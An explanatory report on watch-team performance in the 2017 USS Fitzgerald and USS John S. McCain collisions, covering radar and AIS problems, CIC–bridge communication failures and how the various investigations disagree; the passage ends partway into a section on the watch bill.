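# Watch-Team Performance in the 2017 USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain Collisions

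## The two ships, their watch teams and the collisions

In the summer of 2017, two US Navy destroyers based at Yokosuka, Japan, collided with merchant ships. The USS Fitzgerald collided with the Philippine-flag container ship ACX Crystal off Japan's Izu Peninsula on 17 June, and the USS John S. McCain collided with the Liberian-flag tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait on 21 August. Seven sailors died on the Fitzgerald and ten on the McCain. Nobody on either merchant ship was hurt. The Navy judged both collisions avoidable.

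The sailors on watch had radar, computer plotting and electronic charts, which exist largely to prevent such accidents. One common explanation is that this equipment had weakened the older skills of plotting by hand, keeping a lookout and handling a ship without aids. Whether that is right depends on who stood where on those two nights, what each person had to do and which tools were within reach. These details are better documented for the Fitzgerald, mainly because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the ship's watch position by position.

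### The bridge and the combat information center

Watchstanders drive a destroyer from the bridge, which has windows, the wheel and the engine controls. The combat information center (CIC) is an interior room where watchstanders work from screens, turning sensor data into a picture of the surrounding ships and aircraft, looking for threats and directing the ship's weapons. They also help the bridge keep track of traffic. The officer of the deck (OOD), on the bridge, is responsible for the ship's safe navigation during the watch and decides where it goes, informed partly by the CIC.

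On the Fitzgerald, the commanding officer's standing orders required the bridge and the combat information center (CIC) to check each other. According to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* (2020), the CIC had to track every contact (another ship or object detected by radar, eye or radio signal) that would pass within a certain distance and report it to the officer of the deck (OOD). For closer contacts, the CIC also had to calculate their course, speed and how near they would come. The OOD had to ensure that the CIC did this and that people on the bridge made the same calculations independently.

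The watch on duty at the time of the collision began at 22:00 on 16 June and was due to end at 02:00. These were its main positions.

| Position | Duty | Line of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| **Bridge** | | |
| Officer of the deck | Navigates the ship safely; in charge of the bridge | Calls the commanding officer as standing orders require |
| Junior officer of the deck | Recommends how to deal with traffic, from radar and manual plots | Officer of the deck |
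| Conning officer | Relays steering and engine orders; an entry-level post | Officer of the deck |
| Quartermaster of the watch | Plots the ship's own movement | Makes recommendations to the officer of the deck |
| Helmsman | Steers and sets thrust | Takes orders from the conning officer and officer of the deck |
| Boatswain's mate of the watch | Manages the enlisted sailors on the bridge | Officer of the deck |
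| **CIC** | | |
| Tactical action officer | Oversees the ship's defense; ensures that the CIC supports the bridge | Head of the CIC |
| CIC watch officer | Supervises the CIC's work; ensures that contacts are found and reported | Sends evaluated information to the bridge and others |
| CIC watch supervisor | Plots contacts by hand | CIC watch officer; gives the results to the bridge |
| Surface warfare coordinator | Assembles the plot of nearby ships | Warns the bridge of contacts that may affect the ship's movement |
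| Surface warfare supervisor | Finds ships on radar and enters them in the plot | Surface warfare coordinator |
| Optical sight system operator | Finds ships with a camera | Surface warfare coordinator |

Three people in the CIC had a duty to tell the bridge about traffic: the watch officer, the watch supervisor and the surface warfare coordinator. The surface warfare coordinator combined radar, camera and radio information into the CIC's version of the surface picture, the crew's shared record of where nearby ships are, where they are heading and how close they will pass.

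The list leaves out most of the CIC. The NTSB put the number of people on watch there at 20, and its analysis counted seven with some responsibility for the surface picture, although its list has six. The ACX Crystal, about one and a half times as long as the destroyer, had two men on its bridge that night, a second officer and an able-bodied seaman. The number of people on watch does not by itself explain what went wrong on the Fitzgerald, although how rested and practiced they were is a separate question.

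### Finding other ships and working out how close they will come

The Fitzgerald had two radars for finding ships on the surface. The SPS-73 mainly served the bridge and the SPS-67 mainly served the CIC. Both are short-range radars with minor technical differences, and watchstanders in either room could use either one.

A radar echo on its own gives only a contact's bearing and distance. The crew used the automatic radar plotting aid (ARPA) to compute a contact's course, speed and future closest approach, which it can do only after the contact has been "acquired". An operator acquires a contact by placing a cursor over the echo and pressing a button, which sailors also call hooking it, or sets distance and time limits within which ARPA acquires contacts automatically.

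A moving ship's automatic identification system (AIS) broadcasts its name, position, course and speed by radio every 2 to 12 seconds. The Fitzgerald received these broadcasts and displayed them on a dedicated laptop, which could also calculate how close other ships would pass. Under Navy practice at the time, it did not send its own, so officers on other ships had to find the destroyer by eye or by radar, and its builders had shaped it to return a small radar echo.

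The voyage management system (VMS), the Navy's electronic chart and navigation software, showed contacts acquired on the SPS-73 over a chart on bridge and CIC displays. The VMS did not receive data from the SPS-67. For visual observation, the CIC had the optical sight, a camera system that works at night, and the bridge had its windows and a large pair of binoculars known as the "big eyes".

The last tool was the maneuvering board, a printed sheet for plotting contacts by hand. The plotter treats the ship as fixed at the center and marks a contact's bearing and range, then marks them again after a set interval, usually three minutes. A line extended through the marks shows the path the contact will follow relative to the ship if neither changes course or speed. The point on that line nearest the center is the closest point of approach (CPA), where the distance between the two ships will be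 smallest. The plotter then finds the contact's true course and speed by drawing the ship's own motion and the contact's relative motion as arrows and adding them end to end. ARPA does the same geometry automatically.

The arithmetic is short. If the two ranges are R₁ and R₂, the bearing has changed by an angle θ, and the marks lie a distance d apart, then

CPA = (R₁ × R₂ × sin θ) / d.

It follows that if the range is falling and the bearing hardly changes, the CPA is close to zero and the ships are going to hit. Figures from Japan's counterpart to the NTSB show what this looked like on 17 June. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Marine Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the two ships were 2.24 nautical miles apart at about 01:26:55 and 1.67 miles apart a minute later, and over that minute the bearing between them moved by 0.2 degrees. The formula gives a CPA of roughly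 0.02 mile, or some 40 meters. The bearings carry only one decimal place, so the figure is rough, but three times as much would still be less than the destroyer's length of 154 meters. (All miles here are nautical miles, about 1.85 kilometers.)

Captains use the closest point of approach (CPA) to set when their officers must call them. The Fitzgerald's commanding officer wanted a call about any ship with a CPA under 3 miles. The master of the ACX Crystal told his officers to keep every ship at least 1 mile away and to call him if they could not.

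### Who has to give way

Under the international collision regulations, known as the COLREGS or the rules of the road, two crossing ships have different duties. The ship that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side is the give-way vessel. It must keep out of the way by early and substantial action and, if it can, avoid crossing ahead. The other is the stand-on vessel, which holds its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can predict its movements. The stand-on vessel may also act once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not doing enough. An officer who is unsure of the other ship's intentions should sound at least five short blasts on the whistle.

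A ship carries a green sidelight to starboard and a red one to port. An officer who sees a crossing ship's green light at night is therefore looking at its starboard side, and that ship must keep clear. The second officer of the ACX Crystal applied this rule to the light he saw to port. He later told investigators that he had thought, "you are the green light, you are supposed to alter course."

The rule suits a destroyer, which can turn and slow far more sharply than a loaded container ship. The NTSB concluded that a substantial turn to starboard or a reduction in speed would have taken the Fitzgerald safely behind the ACX Crystal.

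### The two collisions

The Fitzgerald left Yokosuka at 11:30 on 16 June, took on ammunition, ran helicopter and then small-boat operations until 23:03, and headed out to sea for Subic Bay in the Philippines. The commanding officer left the bridge at about 23:00 and the executive officer, his second-in-command, half an hour later. Soon after 01:00 the destroyer, southbound at about 20 knots, was approaching three container ships heading east-northeast, all to starboard: the Wan Hai 266, the ACX Crystal about 2 miles beyond it, and the Maersk Evora farther south. Visibility was good. The officer of the deck picked up two of the ships on radar at about 12 miles, about 22 minutes before the collision, but did not turn well clear or slow down, and the combat information center gave the bridge little help. The destroyer passed ahead of the Wan Hai 266 and into the path of the ACX Crystal. Nobody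 on either ship used the radio, and both watch officers began to maneuver only in the last minute or so. At 01:30 the ACX Crystal's bow struck the Fitzgerald's starboard side. Its bulbous bow, the rounded projection below the waterline, opened a hole that the US Navy measured at about 13 by 17 feet, which flooded a compartment where off-duty sailors slept. The Japan Transport Safety Board placed 35 people there, of whom 28 got out and seven drowned. Three others on the ship were injured, including the commanding officer, whose cabin was crushed by the upper part of the bow.

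Before dawn on 21 August, the McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the westbound traffic lane of the Singapore Strait. More than 83,700 ships of over 300 gross tons passed through the strait in 2016, according to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*. The destroyer's crew thought they had lost steering, but they had unintentionally transferred control of it to another station. While they tried to get it back, the ship swung to port into the tanker's path, and the two collided at 05:24. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* puts the destroyer's damage at more than $100 million and the tanker's at about $225,000, while the Fitzgerald's damage was more than $300 million.

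### The investigations and their limits

Much of what the Navy learned about the collisions is not public. It ran three investigations of each one. The Chief of Naval Operations, the service's senior officer, explained in a cover memo to the published reports that he was keeping the command and admiralty investigations under legal privilege to protect the government's interests in future litigation. The third, a line-of-duty investigation, was not privileged, but its only purpose was to establish that the sailors had died in the line of duty, so that their beneficiaries could receive compensation.

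The US Navy prepared a separate public report on each collision, both dated 23 October 2017, and released them on 1 November. The reports are clear and often blunt about failures of seamanship, but they are summaries, accompanied by a timeline, photographs and an account of the flooding, and readers cannot trace most findings to a witness or a record. In a note added to *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017), the Navy acknowledged that its diagrams had wrongly shown the Alnic MC in the eastbound lane, against the traffic, and that it had given inaccurate headings in the Fitzgerald case.

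The Navy completed the Comprehensive Review in October 2017 and released it on 2 November. Admiral Phil Davidson, head of US Fleet Forces Command, conducted it to look for systemic causes behind the two collisions and similar incidents of the preceding year, according to the US Navy's *Navy Releases Results of the Comprehensive Review of Surface Force Incidents* (2017). The review is more useful for finding patterns across ships than for learning what one watchstander did. Rear Admiral Fort's internal report on the Fitzgerald describes the state of the combat information center (CIC) and the crew in much more detail, but outsiders know it through the newspaper Navy Times and depend on what its reporters chose to quote and describe.

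The NTSB's two reports are the most useful sources on the watch teams, though both have gaps. For the Fitzgerald, the board delegated the interviews and document gathering to the US Coast Guard and based its analysis on the material the Coast Guard collected. NTSB staff saw the VMS screenshots, the video from the optical sight, the deck log, the watch bill and the training records of the main watchstanders, so they could check what people said against recordings. Readers cannot do the same because the Navy protects all of this material from release. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) was published with passages redacted because the Navy had designated them controlled information. The board does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

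This difference in purpose probably explains some differences in emphasis. In its November 2017 release, the Navy attributed the McCain collision primarily to complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedure. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. For the Fitzgerald collision, the NTSB put the bridge team's failure to give way first and listed ineffective Navy oversight as a contributing factor.

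Two other countries investigated because the collisions took place in their waters. Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau published *Collision between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018) in March 2018, more than a year before the NTSB's report on the same accident. It also avoids apportioning blame. Its central finding about the crew, as Blenkey (2018) summarized it in *Singapore report* for the trade magazine Marine Log, is that the McCain's sailors "likely" lacked the knowledge they needed of the steering controls.

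The Japan Transport Safety Board, which investigated the Fitzgerald collision, could not interview any of the destroyer's crew, The Japan Times reported. It relied on the Navy's public report, a Coast Guard factual report, and written statements that the Coast Guard had taken from the commanding officer and three bridge officers. None of those four was on watch in the CIC, so the board's report is weak on the room where much of the tracking should have happened. It is stronger on the ships' tracks, which the board rebuilt almost minute by minute from the merchant ships' AIS records and radar data recorded by the Wan Hai 266.

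The published accounts disagree about the Fitzgerald's track. The US Navy reported that the ship held a constant course of 190 degrees. Both safety boards found that it turned to 200 degrees in the last minutes, and the NTSB calculated that without this turn the destroyer would have passed about half a mile ahead of the ACX Crystal. The NTSB could find no reason for the turn, but according to the Japanese report, the OOD was returning to her planned track.

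The investigations also disagree about what the OOD thought she was looking at. According to the Navy, she mistook the ACX Crystal for another ship that would pass farther off. The Japanese board thought it somewhat likely that her attention was on the Wan Hai 266. The NTSB compared data from three ships and concluded that she was probably tracking the ACX Crystal and the Maersk Evora, and the Wan Hai 266 only intermittently. If the NTSB is right, she had the ACX Crystal on her own radar plot, with a computed CPA, several minutes before the collision.

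## How the Fitzgerald's combat information center lost track of nearby ships

While the officer of the deck was trying to track ships on the bridge radar, the people in the combat information center (CIC) thought they were having a quiet night. Rear Admiral Brian Fort, who led the Navy's internal investigation, interviewed them afterwards. According to *CIC unaware of impending Fitzgerald* (2018), he testified that they generally agreed that they had four or five ships on the plot and nothing within 10,000 yards (about 5 miles).

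The timeline in the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* lists ships passing within 3 miles of the *Fitzgerald* throughout the watch. Watchstanders did not work out the course and speed of some of these ships.

| Time | Ships near the Fitzgerald |
|---|---|
| 23:50 | Overtook one ship within 3 miles |
| 00:00 | Four ships nearby, two of them within 3 miles |
| 00:15 | Passed two ships, one of them within 3 miles |
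| 00:34 | Four ships passed to port, with a closest approach of 1,500 yards |
| 00:58 | Five ships nearby, three of which passed to port within 3 miles |
| 01:08 | Crossed one ship's bow at about 650 yards and passed two others at 2 and 2.5 miles |

That makes about 14 close ships, if the Navy counted none of them twice. Fort said the CIC failed to track 13 ships that it should have tracked, according to Stars and Stripes' *Fitzgerald collision hearing brings ship's ongoing radar problems into focus*. The article covers a May 2018 preliminary hearing on whether two of the CIC's officers should face a court-martial. (It gives the closest pass as 650 feet, probably a mistake for 650 yards.) Lawyers at the hearing presented data from both ships showing that the ACX Crystal had been tracking 25 to 30 ships before the collision and the Fitzgerald four or five.

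Something went wrong in the Fitzgerald's combat information center (CIC) at every stage of plotting and assessing nearby ships. For each ship, the radar has to return an echo that stands out on the screen, and an operator has to acquire and track it. Somebody then has to identify the ship, enter it on the surface plot and judge whether it matters.

### Getting a clear radar picture

A radar sends out short pulses of radio energy and times the echoes to measure distance. A longer pulse carries more energy and so detects ships farther away, but it merges the echoes of objects that are close together. A pulse that lasts a millionth of a second is about 300 meters long, so it cannot separate two objects on the same bearing that are less than 150 meters apart. A longer pulse also strikes a larger patch of sea at once, so the waves send back more unwanted echoes, called clutter. Short pulses therefore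 suit crowded coastal water better.

Fort testified that the SPS-67, the CIC's main radar, was on the wrong pulse that night, which added clutter to the picture. According to Stars and Stripes, defense witnesses replied that engineers set the pulse from a separate room and that the people in the CIC would not have known it was wrong.

The surface warfare supervisor, who operated the SPS-67 radar, had a lot of clutter on his screen, and the surface warfare coordinator knew this. The NTSB found that the coordinator did not tell any of his supervisors. As a result, nobody asked the technician on the watch bill to check whether the radar's tuning or an operator's mistake was causing the clutter.

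It is less clear how much a technician could have done. Navy Times (2019), which obtained Fort's report, wrote that nobody was available to fix the radar. The technician in charge of the ship's radar was on medical leave and had no replacement, according to a ProPublica article quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *We were warned … yet here it is for all to see*. These accounts fit with the NTSB's if the technician on watch was not a radar specialist. Even so, a technician who looked at the screen might have noticed the pulse setting, which could be corrected without spare parts.

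The SPS-67 had also had a dead control button for months, which technicians had covered with masking tape. Fort's investigators found a work order for new buttons that was 194 days old at the time of the collision, so it dated from early December 2016, when the ship was still in the repair yard. They could not find a casualty report, the formal message a Navy ship sends its superiors when equipment fails, and the ship's records still listed the radar as operational. Most of the people they interviewed did not know that the radar's control unit was out of order or what they could adjust.

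Operators often made poor use of the radar adjustments they had. Radars have filters that suppress echoes from rain, but these can also weaken or remove those of ships. Fort wrote that the Fitzgerald's watchstanders used the rain filters when it was not raining. One sailor told Fort's team that he had routinely seen radars so badly adjusted that visible ships did not appear on the screen. Another had seen colleagues ask a supervisor for help with tuning and be told to "do it how you like it." These accounts of habits on board do not establish that a rain filter was on when the ACX Crystal approached, but they help explain why an untidy screen alarmed nobody.

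### Acquiring and following ships by hand

Once an echo stood out on the screen, an operator had to acquire it to start a track. The US Navy recorded a failed attempt to track the ACX Crystal at 01:10, when the container ship was 11 miles away. This attempt was probably made on the bridge, since the officer of the deck told investigators that she had trouble acquiring two ships on the SPS-73 radar at about that distance. The NTSB does not describe an attempt in the CIC.

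Some of the crew's trouble acquiring radar targets came from operator error. The ship's electronics technicians told Fort's team that sailors reported faults that turned out to be their own mistakes. One watchstander called to complain that the radar was not acquiring targets, but he did not know the steps for acquiring one.

The SPS-67 can follow a ship automatically once an operator has acquired it, but the Fitzgerald's crew had turned this function off. Sailors told the investigators that they did not use it because they "don't want to mess it up", and Fort testified that the crew generally accepted that auto-tracking caused problems with the radar. The surface warfare supervisor therefore tracked ships manually, pressing a button to update their positions. According to Navy Times, Fort testified that the supervisor pressed it 1,000 times in an hour to follow four or five ships, when the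 radar could have followed 50 on its own.

A thousand presses an hour is one every 3.6 seconds. If the supervisor was following four or five ships, he was updating each one about every 14 or 18 seconds, respectively. A ship's surface radar usually turns once every two to four seconds, so he was pressing the button roughly once every one or two turns of the antenna.

The supervisor had to press a button every few seconds to keep his existing tracks up to date, which left very little time for anything else. To find a new ship in clutter, an operator has to watch the same spot for several sweeps to see whether an echo stays there, and then acquire it. The supervisor also needed time to adjust the radar, compare his screen with another one and talk to the people beside him. He had to do all of this in gaps of less than four seconds or let his tracks go out of date. At that rate, he would have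 pressed the button about 370 times in the 22 minutes between the officer of the deck's first radar sighting and the collision.

Working by hand also limited how many ships he could follow. He was making 200 to 250 presses an hour for each ship. At that rate, following the 25 to 30 ships that the ACX Crystal was tracking would have taken 5,000 to 7,500 presses an hour, or as many as two a second. Fort called what he was doing "a lot of activity" but said he would not really call it vigilant.

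The figure of 1,000 is a round number given in testimony, and nobody has published a count from the console. ProPublica's figure of more than 1,000 is not independent confirmation, since ProPublica has explained that it reviewed confidential reports that Navy Times also used. The argument does not depend on the exact number, because even at half the rate the supervisor would have had only about seven seconds between presses.

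It is harder to determine whether auto-tracking was faulty. A former combat systems officer of the Fitzgerald, who left the ship before the collision, attributed some of its problems to "a ghost in the machine". She testified that technicians could not reproduce them when the ship was back in port, and that nobody ever fixed them. ProPublica reported that sailors had been unable to make the feature work. An intermittent fault would explain this, but so would mistakes in operating the radar, which technicians had already found to be the cause of other complaints. Whether the crew had given up on a working function out of distrust or the function was broken, the supervisor had to track ships by hand.

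### Identifying ships by radio and by camera

The automatic identification system (AIS) should have made up for much of this, because its data come from other ships' broadcasts and do not depend on a well-tuned radar. The ACX Crystal was transmitting AIS data at the time of the collision. The surface warfare coordinator's job included adding AIS information to the surface plot, and the NTSB found that the information was available to the CIC's watchstanders. The Navy's public report lists the failure to use AIS among the mistakes of key supervisors.

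According to Fort's report, sailors avoided the AIS laptop because it constantly crashed. His team found it tucked behind other consoles in the CIC, and technicians had told others not to move it because the cables were sensitive and a knock could short out the system. The former combat systems officer testified that the Navy had only loaned the equipment to the ship, which limited the maintenance and upgrades her people could do. The laptop would lock up and reject even the correct password until somebody restarted it. It failed outright at least once while she was aboard, and the crew had to wait for a replacement to arrive by mail. The bridge also had limited AIS data. The officer of the deck said that the only readout available apart from the laptop gave a ship's nine-digit radio identification number, course and speed, but not its name or position.

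The AIS laptop was apparently working just before the collision. The surface warfare coordinator told investigators that he suddenly noticed a "pop-up" contact on AIS, and the 2018 account of the hearing identifies it as the ACX Crystal, already dangerously close. A ship that broadcasts every few seconds should not appear suddenly at short range. It would appear that way if the laptop had just recovered from a crash, or if nobody had looked at it for some time. The published evidence does not show which happened. Prosecutors at the hearing faulted the two officers for not complaining about a loose cable that often took AIS down.

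The CIC also had a camera, the optical sight system, whose operator told investigators that he had seen some 80 to 100 ships in the general area during his watch. That is at least 16 times the number on the radar operator's screen, although the comparison is rough because a camera picks up lights too far away to matter and the operator may have counted some ships more than once. Yet the surface warfare coordinator said that none of his support staff reported any targets when he returned to his station in the last 15 minutes before the collision. The camera operator was also very tired, and his supervisor had made him stand up to stay awake.

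When the AIS contact appeared, the coordinator told the operator to point the camera along its bearing. The operator saw a ship, the Maersk Evora, and judged it to be 4 or 5 miles away. He kept turning the camera to the right until the container ship ACX Crystal came into view, so close that he froze for about eight seconds, while the ships closed about another 400 feet. The tactical action officer, who was in charge of the CIC, also saw the Crystal on the camera's screen, but by then she could do nothing.

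### The plot and the screens nobody checked

The surface warfare coordinator was away from his station for part of the ACX Crystal's approach. He said that he scanned his radar, left for the restroom between 01:05 and 01:10, and returned between 01:15 and 01:20, so he was gone for 5 to 15 minutes. The Crystal was about 12 miles away at 01:08 and about 6.5 miles away at 01:19.

The coordinator's absence probably mattered less than it first appears. The surface warfare supervisor and the camera operator were still supposed to be looking for ships. Even if the coordinator came back as late as 01:20, he had ten minutes before the collision, and a large container ship was within about 6 miles. He scanned his radar again and at first saw nothing. The problem was therefore the radar picture or the way he read it, and he would have had the same problem if he had never left.

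No one above him caught the error either. The commanding officer's standing orders required the CIC to plot close ships on a maneuvering board and on an electronic plotting table called the Digital Dead Reckoning Tracer. The NTSB found that the tactical action officer did not require the coordinator or the supervisor to track and report close contacts. Fort testified that her console had recorded 13 actions that night, none of them in the last hour and 13 minutes before the collision. He found a stack of paperwork at her desk, and Navy Times' *Worse than you thought* (2019) quotes his conclusion that she was "most likely consumed and distracted" by it during the watch. He inferred this from the papers and the console record, since nobody he interviewed could remember what she had been doing.

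The hand plot could not make up for any of this because it was not independent of the radar. The CIC watch supervisor drew it in pencil, without a computer, but the bearings and ranges he plotted came from the radar. He also relied on others to tell him which ships were worth plotting, and several people in the CIC told investigators that no ship had come close enough. If a ship's echo never stood out on the SPS-67, the ship was missing from the hand plot too.

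The voyage management system (VMS) console in the CIC displayed contacts from the SPS-73, the bridge's main radar, which the CIC could also use. NTSB investigators reviewed VMS screenshots and found numerous ships within the distances at which the commanding officer wanted ships tracked and reported. Neither the surface warfare coordinator nor the surface warfare supervisor switched to the SPS-73 or looked at the VMS console. The NTSB concluded that if they or the tactical action officer had done so, the team could have tracked the ships and given the officer of the deck information on how to avoid them.

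This is the most persuasive part of the NTSB's account because it rests on recordings rather than tired people's memories. But the VMS showed only ships that somebody had already acquired on the SPS-73, and the officer of the deck had failed to acquire the two ships when she first saw them at 12 miles. The NTSB's comparison of radar images shows her tracking the ACX Crystal from about 01:21, so the VMS console would have given the CIC roughly nine minutes' warning of that ship rather than 22. That was still plenty of time for a destroyer that could turn and slow as quickly as the Fitzgerald. Anyone who switched to the SPS-73 could have seen the ship's echo well before 01:21.

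The Navy's timeline records that at 00:34 four ships passed the destroyer to port and the crew did not hold radar contact on them. However, the NTSB reported that at 00:33 the VMS showed five ships crossing from starboard to port and two more on the starboard bow. Ships reached the VMS through the SPS-73, so somebody must have acquired them on that radar. The Navy may have been describing only the SPS-67, which would be misleading on its own, or its summary may be wrong.

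### How broken was the equipment?

The NTSB wrote that the only malfunction reported on the bridge or in the CIC was a broken SPA-25 radar repeater, a screen that displays a radar's picture at another station. The crew had shut it down, and the NTSB concluded that it played no role in the accident. Fort, by contrast, described equipment that had been failing for months in much of the CIC and on parts of the bridge.

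| Equipment | NTSB | Fort |
|---|---|---|
| SPS-67 radar | Cluttered display; nobody called the technician | Degraded; dead control button; wrong pulse; auto-tracking off |
| SPA-25 repeater | Broken; no role in the accident | Broken for at least four months |
| AIS laptop | Received data that the CIC could have used | Crashed constantly; sailors avoided it |
| VMS | Showed nearby ships on the bridge and in the CIC | Bridge unit locked up and took minutes to reset; commanding officer's unit stripped for parts |
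| "Bright Bridge" console | Not mentioned | One console stripped to repair another; work order 135 days old |

The difference comes partly from what each had access to. The Navy gave the NTSB the combat systems department's equipment status reports for 13 June, four days before the collision. These were supposed to list both failed equipment and working equipment that needed repair. Fort's report is not on the NTSB's list of protected Navy documents that its investigators saw.

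Fort went aboard and found food waste, exercise equipment and a spilled bottle of urine in the CIC, and graffiti on its status boards, although the collision had not hit the room directly. His team interviewed dozens of sailors and searched the ship's repair records. They found work orders for the taped-over button and the Bright Bridge console, but no casualty report (a formal report of failed equipment) for either. An investigator who relied on casualty reports could easily have missed both faults. Interviews might not have revealed the button either, because most of the people Fort's team spoke to did not know about it.

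There are also reasons to be cautious about Fort's report. He submitted it 41 days after the collision, and the Navy had commissioned it partly to prepare for lawsuits. Defense lawyers at the 2018 hearing called it biased, and one said the investigation had "started with the result". They pointed out that his interviews survive only as summaries, which nobody asked the sailors to check, and argued that some summaries misrepresented what the sailors said. The hearing officer still admitted the report as evidence.

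Those criticisms apply much more to what Fort wrote about individual officers than to what he found wrong with the equipment. A Navy investigator preparing for lawsuits had no obvious reason to exaggerate how badly the Navy had maintained its ship. The defense also relied on the equipment's poor condition, and one defense lawyer called the Fitzgerald "a wreck of a ship". Stars and Stripes reported that both sides agreed the information reaching the CIC was incomplete at best. The Navy's public report also refers to radar faults that operators and supervisors had come to accept as routine.

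Technicians were due to inspect the VMS in April 2017, but the Navy changed the ship's schedule and sent it to sea. ProPublica reported that the SPS-73's antenna was near the end of its life and that the Navy put off replacing it that month so the ship could patrol near North Korea. The SPS-73 sometimes locked up or showed the destroyer heading the wrong way. A third radar, used for warfare, was slow to acquire targets, and someone had written on its repair report, "Problem known since 2012. Declared hopeless." The former combat systems officer testified that faults serious enough to require higher permission to sail had been a "show stopper" in her previous assignment, but the Fitzgerald's crew found a part and got under way.

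The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In both, the SPS-67's display was cluttered and nobody tried to get it fixed, the SPA-25 was out of use, the watch had AIS but made little use of it, and the CIC followed only a handful of the ships around it. The NTSB ruled out the broken repeater as a cause, and its formal findings also ruled out the weather and both ships' steering and propulsion. It made no finding on the taped-over button, the auto-tracking or the laptop's crashes, so it did not clear all of the Fitzgerald's equipment.

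Poor equipment explains much of what happened at the SPS-67, including at least part of the clutter and why the supervisor spent his watch pressing a button. It also explains why sailors had stopped trusting the AIS laptop. It does not explain why nobody looked at the VMS console or switched to the SPS-73. Both had a history of faults, but the screenshots show that they were working well enough that night to display ships the CIC was not tracking. A Defense News reporter whose colleague had obtained Fort's report came to a similar view. The reporter believed that the Navy's admirals and civilian leaders had failed the ship, but warned readers against concluding that its condition had caused the accident.

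The Navy's legal process did not settle how much blame the people in the CIC deserved. Fort had written that the tactical action officer was derelict in her duties. The officer who presided at her preliminary hearing recommended against a court-martial, but the admiral in charge of the cases overruled him. In January 2020, Military Times' *Navy board of inquiry clears Fitz lieutenant in fatal ship collision case* (2020) reported that a board of inquiry, which decides whether an officer should stay in the Navy, had voted 3–0 in her favor.

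## What the combat information center and the bridge told each other

On the Fitzgerald, the people in the combat information center (CIC) thought there was almost no traffic, while the officer of the deck (OOD) was looking at ships that she could not get her radar to track. The CIC and bridge teams could have corrected each other, and the commanding officer had written his standing orders so that they would.

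### Four calculations and a call

The standing orders called for four separate calculations of the course, speed and closest point of approach (CPA) of any ship that would pass close. The CIC was to make two, one by maneuvering board and one by electronic plotting table, and the bridge was to make two more, one with an electronic aid such as ARPA and one by another maneuvering board.

Repeating a calculation catches mistakes only if the two versions can go wrong separately and somebody compares them. The Fitzgerald met the first condition reasonably well because its bridge and combat information center normally used different radars, so clutter on one did not necessarily spoil both pictures. The comparison was weaker because it depended on people in the two rooms talking to each other.

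According to the NTSB's interviews, the bridge and the combat information center (CIC) told each other little, although the bridge had found ships and some people in the CIC had seen ships on the camera or knew that the Fitzgerald was changing course to avoid them. The NTSB describes no report from the CIC about the ACX Crystal before the last moments, and no request from the bridge for help. The crew seems to have made only one of the four calculations for that ship, on the bridge's ARPA.

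The OOD had good reason to ask the CIC for help at 01:08, when she saw two ships on the SPS-73 at 12 miles and could not acquire them. Given the state of its plot, the CIC might have had little to tell her. But it held nothing within 5 miles, and a question about two ships at 12 miles would have given it a reason to look harder, 22 minutes before the collision.

As the last check, the commanding officer wanted a call about any ship whose closest point of approach (CPA) would be under 3 miles. The call was due when the ship was 5 miles away or 20 minutes before the CPA, whichever came first. Ships closing at 30 knots cover 10 miles in 20 minutes, so the 20-minute limit came first for crossing traffic. For the ACX Crystal, the call was due at about 01:12, when the ships were 10 miles apart.

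The OOD called the commanding officer once, at about 00:33, to discuss five ships crossing from starboard. The destroyer then moved as much as 3,800 yards off its planned track and passed behind all five, staying just under a mile from the nearest. That was the correct way to deal with crossing ships, but the watch did not do the same an hour later. The OOD did not call him again, and the timeline in the US Navy's report on the collision lists six times between 23:50 and 01:25 when she should have reported ships and did not. She told investigators that she had planned to make an "after the fact report" about the ACX Crystal. The NTSB described this as a deliberate breach of explicit instructions, and thought that the commanding officer would probably have made her act if she had called.

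Following the order would have been a burden, though, because about 14 ships came close between 23:50 and 01:08, or one every five or six minutes. An OOD who obeyed it strictly would have repeatedly woken the commanding officer, who would have done better to stay on the bridge. The NTSB similarly concluded that the commanding officer should have assigned a more experienced officer to help the bridge team through the coastal traffic.

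The commanding officer's standing orders also required the OOD to tell him if the ship strayed a set distance from its planned track, and before he left the bridge he doubled that distance for the night. He told investigators that he wanted to give the OOD more room to avoid traffic, and to "get a little more sleep before the next day." Neither reason was foolish, and the 3-mile rule still applied. But a ship leaves its track when it avoids traffic, so the change made the OOD less likely to have to call him when she was busiest.

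### A transit nobody briefed

The officers held a navigation briefing that included a risk assessment at 09:00 on 16 June, before the ship left Yokosuka. They held no such briefing for the night passage south. The executive officer discussed the route with the navigator, who discussed it separately with the commanding officer. The tactical action officer said that nobody had talked about the route or the likely traffic after the ship left the Tokyo Bay area, and that such discussions were not normally held.

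The heavy traffic was predictable, as an official American planning guide for mariners noted the area's congestion and frequent collisions. Ships bound for Tokyo Bay came through a traffic separation scheme, a set of one-way shipping lanes laid out by coastal authorities, and the destroyer's route crossed their path. According to the US Navy, the supervisors responsible for the ship's track did not know about the schemes in the area or the expected direction of traffic, and the approved track did not account for the schemes.

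The commanding officer's orders told the crew to broadcast the ship's position on AIS in areas of dense traffic, but the Fitzgerald was only receiving signals. The NTSB inferred that the crew may not have recognized the area as busy. The crew may instead have been following the Navy's general practice of not broadcasting, so this is weaker evidence than the tactical action officer's account.

The NTSB thought a briefing might have led the officers to see that they would be crossing several streams of traffic, and so to keep a senior officer on the bridge. That is plausible, though nobody can test it. More certainly, the CIC would have started the watch expecting ships from starboard, so an empty plot would have looked suspicious.

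### The backup who did not know he was the backup

The commanding officer knew his watch teams were short of experience after most of a year in a shipyard. He said his officers had revised the watch bill at least six times before sailing, to put senior people in the controlling positions and provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake.

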